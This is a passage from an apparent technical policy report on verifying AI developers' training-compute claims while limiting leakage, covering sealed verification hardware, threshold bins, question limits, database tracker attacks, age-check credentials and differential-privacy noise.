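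The objection is right about these rules. It has less force against laws that assign duties based on compute, because there the total determines whether a duty applies, although it doesn't show whether the developer has carried it out. Even a simple limit on compute depends on finding undeclared runs. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* treats it as an open question how well measurements of a data centre's power use can limit hidden computation when the operator is trying to evade them.

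MIRI would collect far more detailed evidence, enough to identify each use of a model, but the developer wouldn't have to disclose it in detail. In the draft's design, devices on the network cables record fingerprints of all the data passing through, and the verifier receives only the fingerprints. The verifier later picks some of these at random. The developer feeds the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside its own facility, which rerun the work, check it against the rules and release a brief verdict.

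Other groups have proposed parts of such a system. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe the fingerprinting equipment and expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* offers three ways to rerun the work confidentially. The developer can rerun it in an enclosure the verifier controls, the verifier can rerun it in an enclosure the developer controls, or the developer can supply a zero-knowledge proof.

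Nuclear arms control provides a precedent for releasing so little. MIRI cites CIVET, a system that analyses radiation measurements from a warhead and shows inspectors only a "go" or "no go".

A sealed environment can leak less than separate threshold claims by combining them into one verdict. Suppose a treaty requires that a run stay below 10^27 FLOP, that the model be on an approved list and that its reasoning be readable. Three separate yes/no answers have eight possible combinations, so they can leak up to 3 bits. A single verdict of "compliant" or "not compliant" covers all three rules and leaks at most 1 bit. But after a "not compliant" verdict, the verifier doesn't know which rule the developer broke and has to investigate further.

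A coarse result protects the developer only if the list of questions is also fixed. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a system in which a language model in a sealed environment inspects private files and answers only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Rowstron built the system and tested it on the code behind 21 computer science papers. The verifier writes the questions, and Rowstron acknowledges that a verifier could use them for a binary search. He suggests a limit of about 40 questions per session, but ten are enough to find the compute figure in the running example to within 1%.

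MIRI's design has a similar weakness. It lets verifiers re-examine old records with new software. The draft presents this as an advantage because a cheater can't predict what later software will detect, but each new test of an old run can also create a new cut. The developer would need the right to approve each program and reject any that would split a permitted bin.

The sealed environment also rests on demanding assumptions about hardware and security:

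- The recording devices cover every connection through which the monitored machines could send out results.
- At least three computers check the data, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They come from separate supply chains and have no weakness in common.
- The computers have no outside connection except the controlled channels for questions and verdicts, and guards, cameras and sensors prevent tampering.

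MIRI stresses that even a few leaked bits could matter, because the verifier's machine handles the developer's most sensitive data. It also quotes a review of nuclear verification that found no accepted way to prove that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities.

A verifier can get around the fixed list by causing a deliberate fault. The computers release a verdict only if they agree, so the verifier could secretly program its machine to disagree whenever the run exceeded 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If no verdict appears, the verifier learns that the run exceeded that figure, even though the treaty didn't permit it to ask. MIRI notes that each such fault can leak one bit, and proposes that the parties agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate before they investigate.

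### Can coarser answers inform the public better?

The coarse bins discussed so far protect the developer by giving the verifier less information. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) shows that coarse bins can sometimes help both sides. In the paper's model, a certifier measures product quality exactly and wants the public to know as much as possible. Certification is voluntary and has a fixed cost for the seller. If the certifier publishes exact scores, mediocre sellers don't apply, because a mediocre score isn't worth the cost. If it publishes only "pass", mediocre sellers share a grade with better ones and have more reason to apply.

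To apply this to the running example, suppose investors pay a developer $10 million more for each tenfold increase in the size of its run, and certification costs $16 million. The table shows which developers apply under three schemes and the typical error in investors' estimates across all developers, including those that don't apply.

| What the certifier publishes | Runs that developers submit (FLOP) | Share of developers | Typical error |
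|---|---|---|---|
| The exact figure | Above 1.6 × 10^28 | 20% | Factor of 6.7 |
| "Pass" above 10^27 | Above 10^27 | 50% | Factor of 3.8 |
| "Pass" above 4 × 10^26, and the exact figure above 1.6 × 10^28 | Above 4 × 10^26 | 60% | Factor of 2.6 |

Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that the most informative scheme in this model is always either a simple pass or a pass combined with exact grades for the top sellers, never exact grades for everyone. But in this example, a simple pass beats exact figures only if certification costs more than about $12.6 million. If it cost $5 million, the typical error would be a factor of 1.4 with exact figures and 3.8 with a simple pass.

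The model's conditions only partly hold for AI. Laws such as California's are mandatory, so regulators don't need coarse grades to persuade developers to take part. Harbaugh and Rasmusen predict finer grades where labels are mandatory. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its exact energy use. Among the environmental labels they examined from OECD countries, only 5 of the 174 voluntary ones gave exact grades or used more than a few levels, while all 5 mandatory ones did.

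A treaty is closer to the model, because states can refuse to join. But the model assumes everyone wants to appear as high as possible on the scale, and a state under a compute limit may want to appear low. The model also leaves out the value of secrecy. In the model, the top sellers welcome exact grades, but the developer with the largest training run may have the most to hide. The scheme in the last row of the table, which publishes exact figures for the largest runs, would therefore be a poor choice for a treaty.

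The argument about participation could still apply. Suppose that, of ten states considering a treaty, three would accept exact reporting and eight, including those three, would accept reporting in four bins. With bins, the treaty body would know less about the first three states but could check five more against the limit. Whether real states would respond this way is an empirical question that can't be settled with the model.

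The model fits best where certification is voluntary and everyone agrees on what counts as good, as with a certificate for strong safeguards against misuse. Even then, one pass mark may not suit every developer. Harbaugh and Rasmusen show that several coarse grades can be more informative than a single pass mark when the public already expects some sellers to do better than others. A basic pass may be worth the cost to an unknown start-up but not to a leading company that everyone assumes would pass, so the leader needs a higher grade to aim for.

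## Limiting the number of questions

A question limit caps how many attestations a verifier may obtain but lets it choose the thresholds. It suits cases where the two sides can't agree on a fixed list of thresholds, for example because the verifier needs a new one for each suspicion it investigates. q exact yes/no answers leak at most q bits of min-entropy, whatever the prior and however the verifier chooses the thresholds.

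The protection from limiting questions depends on what the verifier already knows. Two answers can raise a rival's chance of guessing the run's size to within a factor of two from 15% to at most 60%. But if the rival has already narrowed the size to a hundredfold range, two answers can make it certain to guess that closely.

### Three answers can settle a decision

Suppose a rival's largest run used 10^27 FLOP, and its next step depends on the size of the developer's run. If the developer's run was smaller, the rival will do nothing. If it was up to twice as large, the rival will match it with chips it already owns. If it was two to five times as large, the rival will buy more chips. If it was larger still, the rival will give up and specialise in small models. Under the even prior, these cases have probabilities of 50%, 7.5%, 10% and 32.5%.

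| Thresholds the rival asks about (FLOP) | Chance that it chooses correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 2 × 10^25, 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 | 58% |
| 10^26, 10^27 and 10^28 | 85% |
| 10^27, 2 × 10^27 and 5 × 10^27 | 100% |

Each set of three thresholds leaks 2 bits by the min-entropy measure, but one set barely helps the rival while another settles its decision. Even when the answers settle the decision, the exact figure can remain very uncertain, since the compute for a run above 5 × 10^27 could still lie anywhere within a factor of 20. A rival that chooses its second threshold after seeing the first answer needs only two questions.

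A question limit therefore works best with a fixed list of thresholds. If the list contains only powers of ten, this rival's chance stays at 85% however many questions it asks. With the limit alone, the developer would have to guess which thresholds matter to the rival.

The limit also has a drawback that a fixed list doesn't. A treaty body that uses its three questions on routine checks has none left when it suspects a breach.

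### What a limit has to specify

If ten verifiers may each ask three questions and they share the answers, they have 30 answers, and only ten are needed to find the figure to within 1%. A limit of three questions across all verifiers prevents this, but the verifiers then compete for those questions. A state friendly to the developer could use them up on useless thresholds to shield the developer from the other verifiers. One solution is for the verifiers to choose the questions jointly and all receive every answer.

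The parties also have to agree on what counts as one question. "Which factor of ten is the run in?" is one question, but with four possible answers it can reveal 2 bits. It is safer to limit the total number of bits, counting each question as the base-2 logarithm of its number of possible answers. A refusal that depends on the secret counts as one of those answers. Questions about the number of chips or the training time have to count toward the same limit, because they also narrow the compute figure.

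Repeated questions are harder to count against a limit. If the figure can't change, a repeat reveals nothing and needn't count. If the figure is a growing total, a repeat can reveal something, but usually much less than a bit. Sixty monthly checks of one threshold reveal at most 5.9 bits in total, so a limit that counted each check as a full bit would be reached about ten times too early.

A limit also requires someone to count the questions. The developer sees every question it answers, so it could keep the count, but verifiers may suspect it of overstating the number to stop early. A verifier that kept the count would have an incentive to understate it. Both sides can avoid this dispute by signing a numbered record after each answer. Alternatively, the treaty body could issue a fixed number of single-use digital tokens, and the developer would answer only requests that include an unused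 one.

### Renewing the limit

An annual limit only slows the search, because the size of a finished training run never changes and each year's questions can continue where the last year's stopped. Suppose the verifier in the running example gets three questions a year and chooses each threshold by binary search.

| Year | Answers in total | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.2 |
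| 2 | 6 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.018 |
| 4 | 12 | 1.002 |

The delay may be enough protection if the figure loses its value quickly. Frontier training compute is growing fivefold a year, so in two years the largest run will use 25 times as much compute as today's record run. A developer that needs longer protection has to insist on a limit on the total number of questions asked while the figure must stay secret.

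A verifier can learn more about a run than a lifetime limit on questions about it seems to allow, because a developer's runs are related. Suppose outsiders know that each of the developer's new models takes three to six times as much compute as the one before. Three answers about the old run narrow its compute to within a factor of 3.2. This also narrows the new run's compute to within a factor of 6.3, and three answers about the new run reduce that to 1.26. Dividing the new run's range by three to six then narrows the old run's compute to within a factor of 2.5, without any further questions about the old run. The developer could prevent this by setting one limit on questions for the whole series of models, but verifiers would then have fewer questions for each new one.

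### How permitted queries beat statistical databases

In the 1970s, designers of statistical databases tried to protect individuals by restricting each query separately. A typical system published totals and averages but refused any query about too few people. It also refused queries about nearly everyone, because a user could subtract the answer from the overall total.

Suppose a company's salary database covers 100 employees and answers only queries about groups of 10 to 90 people. Ana is the only woman in a security team of 20. A user asks for the team's total salary and then for the total salary of its men. The database answers both queries because both groups are large enough, and the difference between the answers is Ana's salary. The second group is called a tracker. Jan Schlörer described this method, which requires the user to know enough about Ana to single her out.

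Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, showed that a single "general tracker" can unlock every forbidden group. The user picks any trait T that 20 to 80 of the employees share, such as having been born between January and June. For any small group C,

total(C) = total(C or T) + total(C or not T) − total(T) − total(not T).

The first two groups together include everyone once, and the members of C a second time. The last two together include everyone once, so subtracting their totals leaves the total for C. All four groups are large enough for the database to answer queries about them. Each target after the first takes only two new queries, because the totals for T and "not T" stay the same. Denning and colleagues found that almost all databases have a general tracker and that it is usually easy to find.

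A rule that sets a minimum width for each compute claim fails in the same way. Suppose a developer is allowed to prove that its run lies within any range that spans at least a factor of ten. It proves to one verifier that the run used between 10^26 and 3 × 10^27 FLOP, and to another that it used between 2 × 10^27 and 10^29 FLOP. Both claims obey the rule, but together they show that the run used between 2 × 10^27 and 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

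Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, asked how many queries an attacker needs if the database also restricts how much the groups overlap. Suppose every query must cover exactly k people, and any two queries may share at most r of them. The first query that includes Ana also includes k − 1 other people, whose salaries the attacker has to cancel out. Each further query can help with at most r of them, so the attacker needs at least

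1 + (k − 1)/r queries.

If each query covers ten people and any two queries share at most one person, an attacker needs at least ten queries to find Ana's salary, and 19 are enough. The first ten queries each contain Ana and nine other people, and nobody except Ana appears in more than one of them. The attacker arranges the 90 others in a grid, with one row for each query, and then asks about each of the nine columns. Adding up the first ten answers and subtracting the other nine leaves ten times Ana's salary.

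The overlap rule protects Ana only if the database also stops after nine queries, which would make it nearly useless for statistics. If the attacker already knows five of the other salaries, the minimum falls from ten queries to five. Users can also share their answers, so the limit would have to apply to all of them together.

### Limiting knowledge instead of questions

A question limit charges the same for a harmless question as for a revealing one. Mardziel, Magill and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies*, propose to limit what the asker could know instead. Applied to a developer and a verifier, their method has four steps:

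1. The developer assumes a prior for the verifier and sets the highest probability that the verifier may reach for any guess about the secret.
2. When a question arrives, the developer calculates the posterior after each possible answer.
3. If any of these answers would take the verifier above the limit, the developer refuses, even if the true answer wouldn't.
4. Otherwise, it answers, and the posterior becomes the prior for the next question.

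Step 3 makes the method a form of simulatable auditing, so its refusals reveal nothing about the secret.

In one of their examples, an advertiser asks whether a user's birthday falls within the next seven days. Suppose the system refuses any question whose answer could make a single date more than 20% likely. "Yes" would leave seven dates at 14% each, so the system answers, and the answer is "no". The next day, the advertiser asks again. Six of the seven dates in the new window are already ruled out, so "yes" would reveal the birthday exactly. The system therefore refuses the second question, which a limit of two questions would have allowed.

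In the running example, suppose the developer refuses any question whose answer could give the verifier more than a 50% chance of guessing the run's compute to within a factor of two. The number of answers the verifier gets then depends on which thresholds it asks about. If it first asks about 10^27 FLOP, the developer answers, because either answer leaves a range spanning two factors of ten and a 30% chance of a correct guess. The developer then refuses any question that would narrow the range further, because one of the possible answers would leave at most one factor of ten and a chance of at least 60%. If the verifier instead starts at 2 × 10^26 and the answer is "above", it can get a second answer, at 4 × 10^27, because both possible ranges are wide enough.

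Calculating the exact posterior can take too long for complicated questions, so Mardziel, Magill and colleagues' software approximates it. The approximation may overestimate what the asker knows but never underestimates it. As a result, the software may refuse some safe questions. Threshold questions rarely need this approximation.

The weakness is that the assumed prior may be wrong. Suppose the developer assumes the even prior, but the verifier has already worked out from chip counts that the run lies between 10^27 and 10^28. The developer agrees to answer whether the run is above 3.2 × 10^27 because it calculates that the verifier's chance of a good guess will then be at most 40%. In fact, the answer raises that chance from 60% to 100%. A plain limit on the number of questions avoids this problem because its guarantee doesn't depend on a prior.

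A developer can check each question against several plausible priors and refuse if answering would break the limit under any of them. But the verifier in this example starts above the 50% limit, so a developer that included this verifier's prior would have to refuse every useful question. The developer also has to choose the priors without looking at its own figure, because the pattern of refusals would point to the true value if a prior were centred on it. Public estimates are a safer basis, and publishing the assumed prior lets verifiers check that the developer follows the rule.

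### Budgeting for faults

A verifier can also obtain answers by deliberately making its computer in the sealed environment give a different result from the others. Each of these faults can leak one bit, so the 2026 working draft on compute verification discussed in the previous section proposes an agreed fault budget, which limits the number of faults.

The budget can't be zero, because equipment can fail even when nobody is cheating. For example, a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, and the mismatch looks the same as an attack. Suppose 1% of checks fail by accident and the computers carry out 100 checks a month. With a budget of one fault, the parties would face a false alarm in 26% of months. With a budget of three, this falls to about 2%.

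A budget of three faults can leak more than 3 bits, because the verifier also sees which checks failed. A machine that has read the compute figure could signal the value 37, on a scale from 1 to 100, by disagreeing only on check 37. With at most one fault, 100 checks have 101 possible outcomes, or 6.7 bits. With up to three faults, they have 166,751 outcomes, or 17.3 bits, more than enough to locate the run to within 1%. Accidental faults would garble some of these signals, but according to the draft, the system would screen millions of workloads a day, so a hostile machine would have many chances to repeat them.

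The parties could shrink this channel by releasing only the total number of faults at the end of each month. If they tolerate up to three faults, there are four permitted totals, which leak at most 2 bits. But the verifier would have to wait up to a month for its results and wouldn't know which checks to repeat.

Responding to a fault can also leak information. The draft calls for an agreed procedure in which the developer discloses more at each stage until the parties can attribute the fault to error or malice. A verifier could cause faults to get this extra disclosure, so the parties would need to limit what each stage may reveal.

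### How age checks handle repeated questions

Systems for proving a person's age have the same problem. The online discussion *claims for age verification* took place among developers of OpenID, a set of standards for logging in to websites. In it, a contributor from the bank Santander described a query language that lets a website ask whether a user is older than any age it chooses. Others objected that a website could work out the birth date from multiple requests. If a website can compare the birth date with any date, 16 questions are enough to find one day in a century.

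One contributor proposed requiring new consent from the user for each new age requested. Another proposed a fixed list of nine ages between 13 and 75. Most of the systems below use fixed lists, but the lengths vary widely.

| System | What a verifier can ask about | Groups it can tell apart | Questions needed to find the right group |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU age verification app | Over 18 | 2 | 1 |
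| German digital wallet | 12, 14, 16, 18, 21 and 65 | 7 | 3 |
| US mobile driving licence, recommended version | Every age from 16 to 85 | 71 | 7 |
| German identity card | One date of birth per session | Every date of birth | 16 for a range of 100 years |

The EU's age verification app gives a website a single yes/no statement, such as "over 18". The EU Age Verification Solution's *Threat Model* explains that websites don't have to register before they ask for a proof, which keeps the system open and simple to adopt. Nobody can therefore count how often a particular website asks. A hostile website may trick someone into an unnecessary age check, but the app's designers accept this risk because the website learns only whether an anonymous user is over 18. The app typically holds 30 single-use proofs and deletes each one after use to prevent reuse and tracking. This doesn't limit the number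 of questions, because all 30 proofs contain the same statement and users can obtain more.

In Germany's wallet, answers about the six ages reveal a teenager's age more precisely than most adults' ages. They can place a 17-year-old within a two-year range, but a 40-year-old only between 21 and 65. The credential also holds the full date of birth. BMI's *German PID Reference for Relying Parties*, a guide for websites that use the wallet, advises websites to request only the age they need. The list of six ages protects users only if websites follow this advice or users decline requests for the full date.

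The American guidelines do the opposite. The *Mobile Driver's License (mDL) Implementation Guidelines* (2026) from AAMVA, the association of US and Canadian licensing authorities, require a statement for each age that verifiers in the area commonly ask about, such as 18, 21 and 65. They also recommend a statement for every age in a range that covers most licence holders, such as 16 to 85. A "yes" to "over 25" and a "no" to "over 26" show that the holder is 25. A bartender who can see that a customer is between 22 and 29 needs at most three answers to find the exact age.

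A longer list of statements makes each answer fit its purpose better but lets a series of answers reveal more. Under the 2020 draft of ISO/IEC 18013-5, the international standard for mobile driving licences, a reader asking about one age receives the nearest true statement at or above it. Suppose a licence contains only statements for 18, 21 and 65, and a shop asks a 30-year-old to prove that they are over 19. The licence returns "over 21", which is more than the shop needed to know. A 20-year-old couldn't prove that they are over 19 at all. Adding a statement for 19 solves both problems.

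The age clause in the 2020 draft does not limit how many ages a reader may include in one request. The final draft, ISO's *Personal identification* (2021), keeps the clause under the same title, though ISO may have tightened its wording.

A limit for each verifier would be hard to enforce under the American guidelines. A licence may not require a reader to identify itself before releasing standard data, including age statements. To prevent tracking, the guidelines also ban verifiers from fetching data directly from the licensing authority, so the authority doesn't see the questions either. This leaves the holder to count the questions, using an activity log that the app must be able to keep. The app must also show what a verifier has requested and let the holder choose what to share. However, a verifier hardly needs to work out someone's age through repeated questions, because the exact age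 in years is a mandatory field that it can request.

An AI developer can keep count more easily because it knows which treaty body or regulator is asking. It could also borrow a rule from the German identity card. *Advanced Security Mechanisms for Machine Readable Travel Documents* (2010), a guideline from Germany's federal cybersecurity office (BSI), requires a card reader to commit to one date of birth when it authenticates itself. The chip then reports whether the holder was born on or before that date. If the reader sends several dates, the chip uses only the last one.

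This prevents a search within a session, but the guideline's age verification rules don't limit the number of sessions, so a reader that could start 16 of them might still find the exact date. A developer could require verifiers to sign one threshold before each session. It would then at least have a record of every threshold they had tried, and could refuse further sessions once they reached the agreed limit.

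## Adding random noise to the answers

A developer can also protect its figure by sometimes giving false answers. Survey researchers have used this idea, known as randomised response, since the 1960s to ask people about drug use, tax evasion and abortion. In one version, each respondent secretly flips a coin, says "yes" if it lands tails and tells the truth if it lands heads. A "yes" then proves nothing about the person who said it, but the researcher can still estimate the total. If 60% of people say "yes", the coin accounts for 50 percentage points. The other 10 come from the half who told the truth, so about 20% of all respondents would truthfully say "yes".

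A "no" in that version is always true, so a developer whose sensitive answer is "no" gets no protection. A developer needs protection for both answers. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) describes a symmetric version, which gives the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the false one otherwise. The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) sets how much more likely the true answer is than the false one. A smaller ε means more noise.

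Suppose the developer uses ε = 1 to answer whether its run exceeded 10^27 FLOP. The answer is false 27% of the time. Under the even prior, an answer of "above" raises the probability that the run exceeded the threshold from 50% to 73%. An exact answer would raise it to 100%. The table shows the most that one answer can leak on average, under any prior.

| ε | False answers | Maximum Shannon leakage | Maximum min-entropy leakage |
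|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.002 bits | 0.07 bits |
| 1 | 27% | 0.16 bits | 0.55 bits |
| 2.2 | 10% | 0.53 bits | 0.85 bits |
| 4.6 | 1% | 0.92 bits | 0.99 bits |

Noise also limits how much a single unexpected answer can reveal, whereas exact answers have no such limit. *Beyond Epsilon* (Gonze, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) reports that a noisy answer can multiply the probability of any value by at most e^ε, whatever the prior. At ε = 1, that is a factor of about 2.7.

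### From databases to a single figure

Randomised response is a simple case of differential privacy, a definition that computer scientists developed for statistical databases. In the setting of Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, a trusted server holds sensitive records and adds random noise to the true answer to each query. The server's method K is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

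Pr[K(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) is in S].

For example, a hospital could publish how many of its 10,000 patients have a certain disease, after adding random noise that shifts the count by ten patients on average, up or down. This gives ε = 0.1. The noise hides whether any particular patient has the disease and barely affects the count.

A secret compute figure is like a database with a single record. Any two possible figures therefore count as databases that differ in one record, so runs of 10^25 and 10^29 FLOP would have to produce almost the same answers. *Geo-Indistinguishability* (Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) describes the same problem for someone in Paris who asks a phone service for nearby restaurants. If the phone must send almost the same thing wherever the person is, the service can't tell Paris from London and can't give a useful answer. *The Limits of Word Level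 Differential Privacy* (2022) likewise notes that a small ε makes the data practically worthless when each person submits only one record.

Chatzikokolakis, Andrés and colleagues (2013), in *Broadening the Scope of Differential Privacy Using Metrics*, therefore let the protection depend on how far apart two secrets are. For any secrets x and x′ at distance d(x, x′), the method must satisfy

Pr[K(x) is in S] ≤ e^d(x, x′) × Pr[K(x′) is in S].

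Nearby secrets remain hard to tell apart, but distant ones may produce quite different answers. This suits someone who wants to hide their birthday but doesn't mind revealing their age group. It can also require much less noise. In one of the paper's examples, a social network publishes the earliest date on which any member of some group registered, out of about 5,000 possible days. With ε = 0.1, the usual definition requires noise that averages 50,000 days, or 137 years. Giving the same protection only to dates within five days of each other requires an average of 50 days.

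For compute, the natural distance is the number of factors of ten between two figures. To set ε, Andrés and colleagues suggest choosing a radius and the level of protection wanted within it. Suppose the developer wants one answer to at most double the odds between two figures that differ by a factor of two. Then ε is 2.3 per factor of ten, and one answer can change the odds between any two figures by at most a factor equal to their ratio. For example, it can change the odds between 10^27 and 2 × 10^27 FLOP by at most a factor of 2, and the odds between 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP by at most a factor of 100.

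The developer answers a question this way by adding noise to the logarithm of its figure and comparing the result with the logarithm of the threshold. The usual choice is Laplace noise, written Lap(b), which is symmetric around zero and has an average size of b. At the setting above, a run at a hundredth of the threshold gets a false "above" 0.5% of the time, rising to 5% at a tenth, 25% at half and 45% at nine tenths. Plain randomised response gives a false answer equally often however far the figure is from the threshold.

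The guarantee holds whatever the verifier already knows. If a rival has narrowed the run to between 1 and 2 × 10^27 FLOP, one noisy answer can still at most double the odds of any figure in that range over any other. An exact answer about a threshold of 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP would rule out about half the range.

### Repetition averages the noise away

Every noisy answer is at most e^ε times as likely under one figure as under another. If the noise is independent each time, these factors multiply, so a given series of k answers is at most e^(kε) times as likely. By Bayes' rule, the verifier's odds between the two figures change by the same factor:

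new odds ≤ old odds × e^(kε).

With ε = 1, ten answers can multiply the odds by up to e^10, or about 22,000. The usual gain is smaller because false answers cancel some of the true ones. If the verifier repeats a question until "above" leads "below" by five, or the reverse, it will be 99% sure of the answer after about 11 questions on average at ε = 1. At ε = 0.1, where each answer is little better than a coin toss, reaching the same certainty takes about 900 questions. Noise slows a binary search but doesn't stop it, so a verifier could find the figure to within 1% with about 120 answers at ε = 1.

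Google, Apple and Microsoft have all used noisy reports to collect statistics from their users. According to *Randomize the Future* (2021), simply repeating the process weakens such a system's privacy guarantee in proportion to the number of reports.

For many answers with a small ε, the parties can use a tighter bound if they accept a small chance that it fails. For 100 answers at ε = 0.1, adding the ε values gives 10, while a formula that Rogers and colleagues cite gives 6.3, with a one-in-a-million chance of a larger loss. The odds can then change by a factor of about 550 instead of 22,000, which is still far too much for a secret the developer needs to keep.

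### Paying only for "above"

AboveThreshold, the basic form of what computer scientists call the sparse vector technique, avoids most of this cost when nearly all the answers are "below". Kaplan, Mansour and Stemmer (2020), in *The Sparse Vector Technique, Revisited*, set it out in full. Applied to monthly checks of a developer's training total, it works as follows:

1. The parties choose a unit, such as a 10% difference in the total. The method will make it hard to distinguish two histories that differ by at most one unit at every check.
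2. A trusted device adds Lap(2/ε) units of noise to the threshold. It does this once and keeps the result secret.
3. At each check, the device adds fresh noise of Lap(4/ε) units to the developer's total.
4. If the noisy total is below the noisy threshold, the device reports "below" and waits for the next check. Otherwise, it reports "above" and stops.

The whole process is ε-private however many checks there are. Sixty independent noisy answers would have cost 60ε.

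Lyu, Su and Li (2016), in *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, prove why "below" answers reveal so little. Suppose developer B's total is 10% higher than developer A's at every check, and A gets sixty "below" answers in a row. With the same noise at each check, B would get the same sixty answers if its secret threshold were one unit higher, because that one change makes up for the difference at every check. Because the threshold noise has a scale of 2/ε, a value one unit higher is at least e^(−ε/2) times as likely. The run of sixty is therefore at most e^(ε/2) times as likely for A as for B, and the limit for one "below" is the same.

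The final "above" can add another ε/2 to the privacy loss, because B's total can be higher than A's at some checks and lower at others. Suppose it is one unit higher at the earlier checks but one unit lower at the last. B's secret threshold is already one unit higher than A's to give the same "below" answers, so B needs fresh noise two units larger than A's to get "above" as well. At a scale of 4/ε, a value two units larger is at least e^(−ε/2) times as likely. To continue after an "above", the device has to restart with new noise, which adds further privacy loss. *On Differentially Private Mechanisms for Linear Regression* (2026) describes a version that lets the questioner choose both questions and thresholds based on earlier answers, and limits only the number of "above" answers.

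The method is easy to get wrong. Lyu and colleagues analysed six versions, including their own, and found that only two gave the intended protection. Some of the other four had no limit on the number of "above" answers, and one published the noisy figure instead of the word "above". *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) later gave a computer-checked proof for a version whose questions don't depend on earlier answers.

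This would suit a limit that nobody is supposed to pass, because most developers would only get the answer "below". But it needs a lot of noise. At ε = 1 and with 10% units, the largest upward noise in sixty checks has an even chance of exceeding 15 units, which is enough to make a total at a quarter of the limit look like a breach. *Clustering Algorithms for the Centralized and Local Models* (2017) gives a cautious formula for the zone around a threshold where answers may be wrong. For 95% confidence that none of the sixty answers is wrong outside this zone, it has to extend (8/ε) × ln(2 × 60/0.05) = 62 units in each direction, a factor of about 380. Raising ε to 10 reduces the factor to 1.8, but the answers could then change the odds between totals 10% apart by a factor of 22,000.

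### Private running counts

A regulator may want regular estimates of a total as well as a warning when the total crosses a threshold. *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation* (Dwork, Naor and colleagues, 2010) studies how to publish a running count without revealing what happened in any one period. Its example is a website where people check whether they have flu symptoms. Health officials want an up-to-date count, and each visitor wants to hide their visit.

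Henzinger and Safavi's *Securing Dynamic Data* compares two obvious methods with a better one. The publisher can add fresh noise to every total, but each event affects all later totals, so the noise has to be very large. It can instead add noise to each period's count and sum the results, but then the errors build up over time.

The better method adds noise to the totals for blocks of one, two, four, eight or more periods. The total for seven months is then the sum of the noisy figures for months 1 to 4, months 5 and 6, and month 7. This sum contains three noise terms instead of seven, and each month affects only a few blocks. Chan, Shi and Song (2010) developed a similar counter in the same year.

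The table gives the standard error of the last total for ε = 1, in units of the largest single-period change that the noise has to hide.

| Method | Five years of monthly totals | Ten years of daily totals |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on every total | 85 units | 5,200 units |
| Noise on each period's count | 11 units | 85 units |
| Noise on blocks | 17 units | 38 units |

For five years of monthly compute reports, adding noise to each month's figure is simpler and more accurate than using blocks, which become worthwhile with longer series. Better designs can improve on blocks only to a limited extent, because the largest error must grow with the square of the logarithm of the number of periods, as Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen (2026) prove in *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting*.

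Such a counter could stop a verifier from subtracting successive rolling totals to find one month's compute. It doesn't hide the overall total, because it is designed to publish a good estimate of that total. Dwork and colleagues distinguish between hiding one event and hiding a person's whole history, which is much harder. If the counter hides one day of a 100-day run at ε = 1, its guarantee for the whole run is only ε = 100, which is practically no protection.

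### Stopping when the budget runs out

A verifier may want noisy answers that reveal little for routine checks, and more reliable ones when something looks wrong. It then decides how much privacy loss to allow as it goes along, but the usual formulas assume that both sides fixed the number of answers and every ε in advance. Rogers and colleagues address this with a privacy filter, a rule that stops the answers before the total privacy loss exceeds a set limit.

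Suppose the budget is 5. A treaty body asks four routine questions at ε = 0.5, which uses 2. One answer looks suspicious, so the body asks a question at ε = 2.2, where 10% of answers are false, and the total reaches 4.2. Another question at 2.2 would bring the total to 6.4, so the filter refuses it. The refusal reveals nothing, because anyone can work it out from the values of ε already used.

Rogers and colleagues prove that this simple addition remains valid when the verifier chooses each ε based on earlier answers. The tighter formula for many small values does not remain valid in that case, but they construct a filter with a similar, slightly weaker bound. They also describe a privacy odometer, which tracks the loss without a fixed budget. A developer could approximate an odometer with a series of filters, each with a larger budget than the last, as *Individual Privacy Accounting via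 a Renyi Filter* (2020) suggests.

Like a plain cap on questions, a filter's budget can run out just when the verifier suspects a breach. No finite budget can cover an exact answer, which has an infinite ε.

### False alarms and missed breaches

The most serious objection to noise is that wrong answers about compliance have consequences. Suppose 100 developers are subject to a limit and five have broken it. With randomised response at ε = 1, the verifier gets 26 false alarms and four true ones on average, and misses one breach, so about seven in eight alarms are false. If only 1% of answers are false, the verifier gets about one false alarm and catches almost every breach, but each answer can leak 0.92 bits, nearly as much as an exact answer.

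Better engineering can't remove this conflict. Suppose the verifier wants to miss only 5% of breaches at ε = 1. A violator then gets the answer "below" 5% of the time, and under the definition a compliant developer can get it at most e times as often, or about 14% of the time. At least 86% of compliant developers would therefore face a false alarm. The distance-based version makes fewer mistakes about developers far from the limit, but it is least reliable close to the limit, where disputes are most likely.

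Noise also gives violators an excuse, because any developer with a bad result can blame chance. A developer that draws the noise itself may also pick a value that produces a passing result. Cryptography can prevent this: the developer commits to a random number, the verifier adds another, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that the noise came from the sum of the two. An accused developer could later open the commitment to show that the noise caused the alarm, but this reveals the exact answer. If innocent developers do this, those who refuse look guilty, so the noise no longer protects anyone.

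### Keeping the noise away from the verdict

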